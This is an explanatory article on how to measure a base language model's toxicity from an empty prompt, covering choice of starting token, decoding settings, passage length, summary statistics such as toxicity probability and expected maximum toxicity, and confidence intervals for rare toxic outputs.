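# Measuring a language model's toxicity from an empty prompt, and what filtering its pretraining text changes

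## What the measurement is and why it starts from an empty prompt

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can write new text by sampling from them. In pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts that text well. Some of that text is abusive, so a model that predicts it well can also write abuse. An unprompted toxicity measurement estimates how often the model does so when its input contains no words. The researcher gives the model only a special token that marks the boundary between documents, lets it write a short passage, and repeats this thousands of times. A second model, called a toxicity classifier, then scores each passage from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic.

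Researchers usually measure a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Chatbots are base models that have had that further training.

### Next-token prediction and the end-of-sequence token

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the standard objective as the log probability of a training document, which splits into one term per token:

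$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_{j} \log \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is the document, *x_j* is its *j*-th token and π is the probability that the model assigns. Over a whole corpus, the sum is largest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one document in fifty opens with "The", the best prediction for the start of a document gives "The" a probability of 2%. The objective does not reward politeness or usefulness. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on the model Gopher, gives an example. When given a bare question, Gopher continued it with a first-person story, something like a blog post, or a string of further questions, because those are the things that follow such a sentence on the web.

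Documents vary in length, but training runs most efficiently on sequences of one fixed length, so developers join documents end to end and cut the stream into equal windows. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3, using windows of 2,048 tokens and a special token between documents. Nothing else separated the documents in a window, but the token gave the model enough information to infer that the text on either side of it was unrelated. The method is still in use. The training data for *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) is a stream of web pages with such a token after each page, cut at fixed intervals regardless of where pages end. OpenAI calls the token "end of text", and the general term is end-of-sequence token.

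After training, the token has a second use. Wherever it appeared in the stream, a new document followed, so the model's prediction right after it is a prediction about how documents begin in general. To sample, the researcher draws a first token from that prediction, appends it, draws a second token given the first, and carries on. With *e* for the end-of-sequence token, the probability of getting the text *x* is

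$$\pi(x \mid e) = \pi(x_1 \mid e)\;\pi(x_2 \mid e, x_1)\;\pi(x_3 \mid e, x_1, x_2)\cdots$$

If every factor matched the corpus, the product would equal the document's frequency in the corpus, and each sample would be a random draw from the kind of text the model learned from. A toxicity rate would then be easy to interpret. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used an automatic classifier to estimate that 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages, are toxic. A model that matched that collection's distribution exactly would write a toxic document about one time in fifty.

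Real sampling only approximates this. The model's probabilities are imperfect, and researchers usually adjust them a little when sampling. They also tend to stop early (Gehman and colleagues stopped at 20 tokens), so they sample only the openings of documents. In training, an end-of-sequence token usually followed an earlier document, whereas in the measurement it stands alone. This difference is probably minor. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how training corpora mark their boundaries, cites the developers of Llama 3, who found that preventing the model from using neighbouring documents as context had little effect in standard pretraining. The effect would probably have been larger if models relied heavily on the text before the token.

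The approximation fails for some recent training recipes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers place an end-of-sequence token at the end of each document but leave the first token of every new document out of the training objective. They also restrict each token's attention to its own document. Training therefore never corrected the model's prediction of what comes after an end-of-sequence token. If a researcher starts Beam from that token alone, the first token of the sample comes from this uncorrected prediction, and the rest of the passage builds on it. Researchers measuring a recent model should check how its developers packed the documents before trusting the samples.

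Some direct evidence suggests that models with the ordinary recipe stay close to their training data when they write unprompted. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pretraining text is public. They had the base models write from an empty string and, separately, continue 1,000-token excerpts from 1,210 documents. They then searched the training corpus for the passage closest in meaning to each output. The unprompted text was closer to the corpus than the continuations were at every passage length they tried, from 50 to 500 tokens, though the resemblance generally weakened as unprompted passages got longer. SmolLM's continuations were only about as close as human writing from outside the corpus. Finding close matches for single passages does not show that the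 model produces each kind of document in the right proportion, which a toxicity rate depends on. The Gopher results are more direct evidence on that question. DeepMind's researchers found that the toxicity of unprompted samples was low, slightly below that of the training data, and did not increase with model size.

### Unprompted and prompted generation

Unprompted generation measures how often a model produces toxic text when nothing in its input encourages it to. Most toxicity tests instead use prompted generation, in which the model continues the beginning of a sentence it is given, so they measure how the model responds to that text.

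Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, ran both kinds of test in 2020, and later work has largely kept their design. Their set of 100,000 sentence beginnings is called RealToxicityPrompts. The project page, Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, gives autocomplete as the motivating case, where a user types half a sentence and the system finishes it. To build the set, the researchers split OpenWebText into sentences, scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each selected sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second for comparison. The prompts average about 12 tokens.

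This design makes toxic material far more common in the set than on the web. Half of the chosen sentences score 0.5 or higher, against 2.1% of OpenWebText's documents. Splitting the sentences to make prompts lowers the toxic share, since the offensive words usually sit in only one half, and about 22,000 of the finished prompts count as toxic. The researchers oversampled toxic sentences on purpose, because a plain random sample would have held few of them. An average over the whole set therefore does not measure how often a model produces toxic output in ordinary use.

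In the unprompted test, Gehman and colleagues had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL each write 10,000 passages from a start token alone. They used the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and a full stop for GPT-1. CTRL, a model from the same period, begins each text with a token naming its source. For each model, they drew 100 passages at random, recorded the highest toxicity score among them, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the highest scores. This average is called expected maximum toxicity, and for GPT-2 it was 0.65. The most toxic of 100 GPT-2 passages therefore typically scored well above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. The figure does not mean that 65% of GPT-2's passages, or anything near that, were toxic.

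Unprompted and prompted tests can give widely different results, as they did for CTRL. The researchers ran it once with the token for web links and once with the token for Wikipedia. With no prompt, the Wikipedia setting had a clearly lower expected maximum toxicity than any of the others. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers supplied sentence beginnings. Under the Wikipedia setting, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, compared with 50% under the web setting. The Gopher results also differed between the two tests. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and larger models followed the prompt more closely, up to about 7 billion parameters. Size made no such difference to unprompted samples.

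An empty prompt suits someone who wants to know what a change in the training text did, because a prompted score mixes the model's own tendencies with its sensitivity to what it is given, and depends on who chose the prompts. But people do type things into models, and a model with a low unprompted rate can still turn abusive at the first hostile sentence, so the unprompted rate is a poor guide to the risk in deployment.

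### What counts as toxic

The definition of toxicity in this literature comes from the moderation of online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective API is a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built for publishers and moderators. It also scores narrower categories such as insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but most studies of language models use the general toxicity score. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The definition will remain in use because other classifiers, including the one Korbak and colleagues used, have nearly the same wording.

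The definition's wording fits a comment thread better than a model's output, because a 20-token fragment of an imaginary web page belongs to no discussion and a human judge has to imagine one that somebody might leave. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) use the definition so that their results can be compared with earlier ones, but they point out that such judgements depend on the rater, the rater's cultural background and the context the rater infers. Their examples of text on which people can reasonably differ include sarcasm and expressions of political discontent.

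They also warn that toxicity covers only part of the harm a model can do. Some harms can't be seen in any single passage. DeepMind's researchers give the example "The woman is a nurse", which is unobjectionable by itself, but a model that wrote it constantly and hardly ever gave a woman another job would be spreading a stereotype. A classifier that reads one passage at a time would give each of those sentences a low score, so the measured toxicity rate would not change. The definition also leaves out falsehoods and leaks of private information. Unprompted sampling can still help measure some of these harms. Korbak and colleagues, for example, used a detector to search unprompted samples for personal details such as email addresses and social security numbers.

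### Why the result points to the pretraining data, and for which models

A base model is trained only on its pretraining text, and an end-of-sequence token adds no content of its own. If two base models have the same design and training procedure but different data, a difference in their unprompted toxicity that is too large to be chance must come from the data. Welbl and colleagues trained the same model on versions of a web corpus with different amounts of toxic text removed, and concluded that toxic training data directly affects the model's toxicity.

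That inference fails for a finished assistant, because its later training also shapes what it writes. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen current open-weight models near-empty openings such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. When they wrapped the opening in a chat template, the markup that marks where a user's message starts and ends, the output was often a short question about what the user wanted. Without the template, the models wrote at length, and their output differed by model family. More than half of the GPT-OSS models' output, for example, was programming or mathematics. These were assistants and reasoning models, so a low toxicity rate in such samples could reflect either clean pretraining data or later training that suppressed the toxicity, and the samples alone can't show which.

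Kwon and Zou used only open models because a company's interface may add hidden instructions or edit the output. For the same reason, the toxicity measurement works only on base models whose weights are public or whose owner lets outsiders request raw completions, as OpenAI did for Gehman and colleagues with GPT-3. Researchers still work with such models. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses pretrained models because they have had no safety training, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) is a replication study on the smallest GPT-2.

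GPT-2's 0.65 is not a reliable estimate for newer base models, because GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and later corpora differ. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, started from its start token alone, tended to write about coding or to open with a question. Program code presumably seldom scores as toxic, so a model that writes a lot of it could show a low unprompted rate even if its ordinary prose were as toxic as GPT-2's. Reading a few dozen samples helps to show what a model writes about before its rate is compared with another's.

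## Generating text from an empty context

To draw unprompted samples, a researcher has to choose a starting token, a rule for picking each next token, a passage length and a number of passages. The first three can raise or lower a model's measured toxicity even though its weights stay the same, and they vary across published studies.

### The starting token

The end-of-sequence token is the obvious starting point for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gehman and colleagues started GPT-1, which was trained on about 7,000 books, from a full stop and a space. These mark the end of a sentence, most likely in the middle of a book, so GPT-1's samples are probably continuations of stories, while GPT-2's are openings of web pages. GPT-1 needed fewer samples than the other models to reach high toxicity scores. Gehman and colleagues point to the toxicity of its books, though the different starting point may have contributed.

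CTRL has no neutral starting point, because anyone sampling from it must choose a control code, a token that indicates a source and therefore a kind of text. Korbak and colleagues had a similar problem with a model trained on sentences tagged "good" or "bad". They started it from the end-of-sequence token followed by the "good" tag, and blocked both tags from appearing in the output. The resulting score applies to the model when given the "good" tag, while their ordinary model started from the end-of-sequence token alone.

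Even a few characters of real text can greatly change the result. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) sampled from two models, both from the start token alone and after the web address of English Wikipedia. One model had ordinary pretraining. The other saw each page's source address before its text for the first 90% of training. The Wikipedia address lowered the average toxicity score of both models, but more so for the one trained with addresses. They report that the address can make toxic output several times less likely. A score measured after such an address describes the model's imitation of one website, so it can't replace an unprompted score.

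To find the right token for a model, the researcher should look up what its developers placed before each document in pretraining. The model's configuration file usually names a beginning-of-sequence token, but the developers may not have used it that way. To check, the researcher can put each candidate token in front of a few hundred real web pages and measure how well the model predicts their first words. The token that preceded documents in training should give the best predictions.

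The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, can also cause errors. Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, add a start token to whatever text they receive. If the researcher has already added one, the model gets two in a row, which may never have occurred in its training data. GPT-2's tokenizer adds nothing, so an empty string produces no tokens, and the software either fails or inserts a default token. Printing the token numbers that reach the model reveals both problems.

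A model may still write fluently when started from a token it was never trained to continue from, so the error is easy to miss. Beam is an example, because its training skipped the prediction after each end-of-sequence token. In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a model with a source address before every document and then tested it without addresses. It averaged 50.3 on ten knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Finishing the training on documents without addresses removed the deficit. These benchmarks measure accuracy, not toxicity, but a model that performs worse from an unfamiliar opening is also a poor subject for measuring toxicity.

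Instruction-tuned models pose a different problem because, given only the markup that comes before a user's message, they can write the user's message themselves. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, collected 4 million instructions from Llama 3 Instruct this way. In the set they made with the larger model, more than half were requests for information. A safety classifier flagged under 1% of the material as possibly harmful. A toxicity rate measured this way would describe the user messages the model generates and reveal little about its pretraining text. Davydov and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their instruction-tuned models a neutral request such as "Generate a text", but the context was then no longer empty.

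### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Researchers can adjust the model's probabilities in several ways before drawing a token. The probabilities come from raw scores, one for each token, and temperature, *T*, divides those scores first. If *u_i* is the score of token *i*, the token's probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_l \exp(u_l/T)}$$

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so the number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step.

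Suppose only four tokens are possible at some step, and the third is an insult. The table gives the chance of drawing each one when temperature is applied before the top-p cut, as in common software.

| Token | Model's own probability | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 63% | 72% | 78% |
| Second | 25% | 26% | 21% | 22% |
| Third (the insult) | 10% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
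| Fourth | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Gehman and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, which in this example would produce the insult about one time in ten. Korbak and colleagues used temperature 0.7 with the same top-p, which would never produce it. The lower temperature raises the combined probability of the two most likely tokens above 0.9, so top-p sampling discards all the others.

Experiments with real models show the same pattern, at least when the prompt is harmless. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 Large and CTRL continue 5,000 story prompts, with up to 200 tokens each. Lower temperatures gave less toxic text. Raising *p* increased toxicity only after it reached 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL. They concluded that toxic tokens tend to fall in the least likely 10% or 20% of the probability mass. A larger *k* also raised toxicity overall,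 although GPT-2 Large's average score stayed near 0.21 for *k* of 10, 20 and 40. With highly toxic prompts, these trends reversed because abusive words were among the most likely continuations.

An empty context probably behaves like the story prompts because an abusive opening is unlikely, so cutting off unlikely tokens should lower the rate of unprompted toxicity. But the reversal suggests that once a sample has begun with abuse, the same cut may keep it abusive, so toxic samples would become fewer but score higher. The cut could therefore affect the average score and the number of toxic samples differently.

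The effect of decoding settings can be large. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, sentence beginnings that mention a demographic group, and measured how often the continuations expressed low regard for that group. For GPT-2 and prompts about Asian people, that share ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% when only *k* changed. Some changes in the settings reversed which of two groups fared worse. Low regard is not the same as toxicity, and these contexts weren't empty. But if decoding settings can reverse a ranking of groups, they could plausibly reverse a ranking of models too, so comparing models under different settings is unsafe.

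Sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation is a good way to learn about the training data, because only then do the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Korbak and colleagues did this when they needed unbiased text from GPT-3 for a separate comparison. However, the model's probabilities are slightly inaccurate. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-2 spreads its probability more evenly across tokens than its training text does, so plain sampling draws rare words too often. A top-p of 0.9, the common setting in this literature, removes some of that error but also some real toxicity. Generating text from a small model takes little enough compute to run both settings, and a difference between two models is more convincing if it appears under both.

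### Passage length and cut-off words

Gehman and colleagues generated up to 20 tokens per passage, stopping earlier if the model produced an end-of-sequence token. Short passages take little compute to generate, and keeping the same limit makes it easier to compare new results with older ones. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often give too little context to judge whether a text is toxic. They also found that a fixed limit can cut a word in half, leaving a piece that may look like an offensive word. For example, "assistant" could be cut to "ass", and a classifier could then flag a harmless passage.

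Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with passages of up to 100 tokens, and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. For their standard model, the chance that at least one of 25 unprompted samples scored as toxic fell from 0.16 to 0.12, even though longer passages have more room for abuse. For a model trained on data filtered to remove documents scoring above 0.2, it fell from 0.09 to 0.03. The filter appeared to reduce toxicity by 44% in the short passages and by 75% in the long ones. Because they changed the length and the trimming together, the effect of each is unknown. They also found that classifier scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer passages, which is a reason to prefer the longer format.

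When trimming, the researcher needs a rule for passages that contain no complete sentence, such as program code or a list of links. If the researcher drops them, the rate covers only prose, and the researcher should report how many were dropped. The researcher also needs a rule for very short passages, because a model can produce an end-of-sequence token immediately and leave nothing to score. Korbak and colleagues required at least 10 tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same minimum from them.

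Models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase in much longer passages. When Kwon and Zou let sixteen instruction-tuned and reasoning models write up to 4,096 tokens, this happened in 6.8% of the outputs, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. The repetition began after about 3,000 characters on average for DeepSeek's models and later for the other families. A 128-token passage is roughly 500 to 600 characters, so it usually ends well before that. Small base models may start repeating sooner, so it's worth checking their outputs for repetition. Toxicity classifiers were also trained mostly on short comments, which is another reason to stop at around 100 tokens.

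### Number of samples and random seeds

Published studies have used from about 4,000 to 100,000 samples. The number a comparison needs depends mainly on how rare toxic samples are, but generation time also affects how many researchers draw. Welbl and colleagues drew 100,000 unprompted samples from most of their models but only 10,000 when they used PPLM, a method that steers the model away from toxic text during generation. Gehman and colleagues had timed PPLM at 14 seconds per passage, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

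A random seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so recording it lets someone else reproduce the samples with the same software and hardware. When several machines share the work, each needs its own seed. Otherwise they may generate the same passages, and the researcher would count duplicates as separate evidence. Repeating the measurement with new seeds shows how much the toxicity rate varies by chance.

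It doesn't show how much two models would differ if developers trained them on the same data but with different random starting weights. Measuring that requires more training runs, which few researchers can afford. For this reason, Gao and colleagues trained each of their models only once, though a check they report suggests that results vary little between runs.

### Why published figures cannot be set side by side

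| Study | Decoding | Passage length | Unprompted samples | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Up to 20 tokens | 10,000 | Highest score among *n* samples, averaged over repeated draws |
| Welbl and colleagues | Top-p 0.9 | Up to 20 tokens; repeated with up to 100 | 100,000 (10,000 with PPLM) | Highest of 25 scores, averaged; chance of a toxic sample in 25 |
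| Korbak and colleagues | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 10 to 128 tokens | 4,096 for the average; 10,240 to plot the spread of scores | Average score |
| Gao and colleagues | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 10 to 128 tokens | 4,096 | Average score |

Gehman and colleagues reported 0.65 for GPT-2 when they took the highest of 100 scores, and 0.44 when they took the highest of 25. The ordinary model that Korbak and colleagues trained, which has the same design as the smallest GPT-2, scored 0.0141. That figure averages all the samples, the great majority of them harmless, while GPT-2's averages only the most toxic sample in each group, so the gap does not show that Korbak's model is thirty times less toxic. Korbak and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature, generated longer passages, and used a different classifier and different training data. There is no reliable way to convert one figure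 into the other.

Some comparisons are safer. In their first set of measurements, Welbl and colleagues used the same 20-token limit, top-p and classifier as Gehman and colleagues, so their standard model's 0.35 for the highest of 25 scores can reasonably be compared with GPT-2's 0.44. Gao and colleagues took their sampling settings and classifier from Korbak and colleagues, so those two sets of averages are roughly comparable too. The strongest evidence still comes from models that one team sampled and scored in the same way, but even those comparisons depend on the settings, as the change in the apparent benefit of filtering from 44% to 75% shows.

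### What a report should state

Dhamala and colleagues found that some studies of bias in generated text left out their decoding details altogether. A reader who wants to repeat or judge an unprompted measurement needs these:

- the exact model version, and whether it is a base model
- the starting token by name and number, and anything the tokenizer or the researcher added to it
- the temperature, top-p and top-k, including any left at the software's defaults
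- the minimum and maximum length, and the treatment of unfinished sentences and empty passages
- the number of samples, the seeds, and how many samples the researcher discarded and why
- the classifier and its version, the threshold, and the exact figure computed from the scores

Publishing the samples helps even more, because other researchers can rescore them with a different classifier. Kwon and Zou released all 256,000 of theirs.

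## Turning scores into a toxicity rate

The classifier gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher has to reduce thousands of these scores to one figure. Published studies use four such figures, which can differ by a factor of twenty or more for the same model.

### Four summaries of the same scores

Suppose a model has written *n* passages and the classifier has given them the scores *s*₁ to *s_n*. The mean score is their plain average:

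$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

The per-sample toxic rate, *p*, is the share of passages that score at or above a threshold, usually 0.5. If *c* of the *n* passages do so, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{c}{n}$$

The other two summaries describe groups of *k* passages, usually 25. Toxicity probability, *T_k*, is the chance that at least one passage in the group reaches the threshold. Expected maximum toxicity, *M_k*, is the average of the highest score in the group:

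$$T_k = P\big(\max(s_1,\dots,s_k) \ge 0.5\big) \qquad M_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(s_1,\dots,s_k)\big]$$

If 98% of a model's passages score 0.02, 1% score 0.6 and 1% score 0.9, its mean score is 0.035 and its per-sample toxic rate is 2%. With *k* = 25, its toxicity probability is 0.40 and its expected maximum toxicity is 0.32. All four figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "0.40" may judge the model very differently from one who sees "2%".

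The mean score uses every passage, so it can show a small shift even when hardly any passage reaches 0.5. But it is hard to interpret, because a mean of 0.02 could come from a model that writes blatant abuse 2% of the time or from one whose passages all score 0.02 and are harmless. Korbak and colleagues reported a mean of 0.0141 for their ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained on tagged sentences. They also found a similarly large drop in the expected maximum score among 25 samples, so the improvement was not just a small shift among harmless passages.

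### From a group of 25 to a single passage

In an unprompted test, every passage starts from the same token under the same settings, and each has its own random draws. The passages are therefore independent draws from one distribution. A single passage is non-toxic with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* are non-toxic with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. This gives a formula for toxicity probability, which the researcher can also turn round to recover the rate:

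$$T_k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad p = 1-(1-T_k)^{1/k}$$

Gehman and colleagues reported an unprompted toxicity probability of 0.33 for GPT-2 at *k* = 25, so the chance that all 25 passages are clean is 0.67. The 25th root of 0.67 is about 0.984, which makes *p* about 1.6%. About one or two in a hundred of GPT-2's unprompted outputs are toxic, not a third. The table converts this and other published figures, including two from Welbl and colleagues.

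| Model | Toxicity probability, *k* = 25 | Per-sample toxic rate | Roughly one passage in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.33 | 1.6% | 63 |
| GPT-2, medium version | 0.45 | 2.4% | 42 |
| GPT-2 after further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 10% | 10 |
| Welbl and colleagues' standard model | 0.16 | 0.70% | 144 |
| The same design, trained on filtered text | 0.09 | 0.38% | 266 |

Toxicity probability can't exceed 1, so it understates differences between models that are often toxic. Further training on toxic text nearly tripled GPT-2's toxicity probability, but its per-sample rate rose more than sixfold. The distortion is small at low rates, because *T_k* is then close to *k* times *p*. The 44% fall in toxicity probability from 0.16 to 0.09 corresponds to a 46% fall in the per-sample rate.

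Rounding causes more trouble when the toxicity probability is low. A probability printed as 0.01 could stand for any rate from 0.02% to 0.06%. Welbl and colleagues printed 0.00 for the longer passages of their most heavily filtered model, which could mean that as many as 20 of the 100,000 passages they sampled were toxic. Reporting the number of toxic passages would avoid this problem.

Researchers who test code-writing models use the same mathematics to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a programming problem works. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) calls reporting pass@k for a single problem "rather pointless", since that figure follows from the success rate of one attempt. An empty prompt is equivalent to a single problem, so an unprompted toxicity probability contains no information beyond *p* and *k*.

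*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, shows that inserting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives an answer that is too low on average. Its unbiased alternative is

$$\hat{T}_k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* passages that include none that are toxic. With 10,000 passages and *k* = 25, the two methods differ by less than 0.001 at GPT-2's rate. The choice of method matters when *n* is close to *k*, as it usually is in prompted tests with 25 continuations per prompt. If one of the 25 is toxic, the first method gives 0.64 and the second gives 1.

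### Why the conversion fails for prompted tests

In a prompted test each prompt has its own rate, *p_i*, because some sentence beginnings invite abuse and others do not. The formula still holds for each prompt separately. But a published figure is an average over many prompts, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write in a form equivalent to

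$$T_k = 1-\mathbb{E}_i\big[(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Converting a prompted toxicity probability with the simple formula gives the lowest average rate it could represent, because the formula assumes every prompt has the same rate. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48, which the formula converts to a rate of 2.6%. If 48% of the prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but 48% of all continuations would be toxic. The real rate must lie between these extremes, and calculating it requires the counts for each prompt.

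Differences between prompts also affect the error bars, since 25 continuations of one prompt are less informative than single continuations of 25 prompts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) accounts for this by resampling the questions first, then the answers to each chosen question. Unprompted samples are not grouped by prompt, so they do not need this two-level resampling.

### The bootstrap and expected maximum toxicity

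Expected maximum toxicity can't be calculated from *p* alone, because it depends on the whole distribution of scores. Gehman and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, which treats the sample already drawn as a stand-in for the model. They repeatedly drew *k* passages at random from their pool of 10,000, returning each passage before drawing the next, for values of *k* up to 10,000.

The random picking is unnecessary, because an exact formula gives the value it approximates. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, it is

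$$\hat{M}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the *i*-th lowest score is the highest in the group. This happens when all *k* picks fall among the lowest *i* scores, but not all among the lowest *i* − 1.

Both versions are less reliable when *k* approaches the size of the pool. Each passage goes back after it is picked, so some are picked more than once and others never. Ten thousand picks from a pool of 10,000 reach only about 63% of the passages and miss the highest-scoring one 37% of the time. Ten thousand fresh passages from the model would contain no such repeats. The estimate therefore tends to be too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* for every *k* above 1, unless all the scores are the same. They were studying how researchers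 report the best of several training runs, which is the same statistical problem. In their simulations with pools of 50 scores, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once *k* reached 20.

Tang and colleagues proposed averaging over all groups without repeats, which removes the bias. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues replied that the unbiased estimate varies more from one pool to the next. They recommend the biased estimate because it was closer to the true value on average in their simulations with pools of 30, and it picked the wrong classifier less often in a comparison of two text classifiers.

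The disagreement between the two estimates matters mainly when each score requires a whole training run. Generating unprompted passages takes so little compute that a researcher can make the pool hundreds of times larger than *k*, which makes the estimates nearly equal. Gehman and colleagues' values at *k* = 25 and *k* = 100 are therefore sound, but their curve is unreliable near *k* = 10,000.

They also give a standard deviation of 0.17 alongside GPT-2's expected maximum of 0.44. This measures how much the highest score varies between groups of 25, not the uncertainty of the 0.44. The pool holds 400 separate groups of 25, so the average highest score is uncertain by roughly 0.17/√400, or 0.01. Their appendix gives 0.45 for the same model, a difference of about that size.

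### Both group measures rise with *k*

A larger group has more chances to include a toxic passage, so both group measures rise with *k*, as *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model, points out when defining them. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity, for example, was 0.44 at 25 samples and 0.65 at 100, and most of the models Gehman and colleagues tested passed 0.9 by 1,000 samples. The same GPT-2 model would have a toxicity probability of 0.15 at *k* = 10, 0.33 at 25 and 0.80 at 100.

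Even the ranking of two models can depend on *k*. Suppose 2% of model A's passages score 0.6, 1% of model B's score 0.95, and all the others score 0. A has the higher expected maximum at *k* = 25 (0.24 against 0.21), but B has the higher one at *k* = 100 (0.60 against 0.52), because most groups of 100 include at least one of B's rarer but higher-scoring passages.

A reader should therefore check that *k* is the same before comparing group measures, even within one study. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, a slow steering method, and 25 for the other methods. If they took the highest score from each set without adjusting for the difference in size, part of PPLM's apparent advantage on prompted text comes from its smaller set.

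### Confidence intervals when toxic passages are rare

Many evaluation results still appear without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing them. The usual error bar is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version for a rate is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

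This formula works badly for rare events. With 3 toxic passages in 1,000, the interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, and a negative rate is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They consider the formula adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. But their simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and toxicity rates lie close to 0, where the formula is least accurate. A sample of several thousand passages may still contain only a few toxic ones, so the number of toxic passages is a better guide than the sample size to whether the formula is reliable.

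Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others, and standard statistical software includes it. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark that uses it, writes it out as

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 toxic passages in 1,000, it runs from 0.10% to 0.88%. For GPT-2, 1.6% of 10,000 passages gives an interval of about 1.4% to 1.9%. Putting both ends into the formula for *T_k* gives an interval for the toxicity probability as well, from 0.29 to 0.37.

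If no passage is toxic, the textbook interval shrinks to zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. The bootstrap fails in the same way, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns, because resampling a pool of zeros produces only zeros. A better bound comes from asking how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

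If none of 1,000 passages is toxic, we can say with 95% confidence that the model's true rate is below about 0.3%. If none of 300 is toxic, we can say only that the rate is below 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.70% would produce no toxic passages in a set of 300 about one time in eight.

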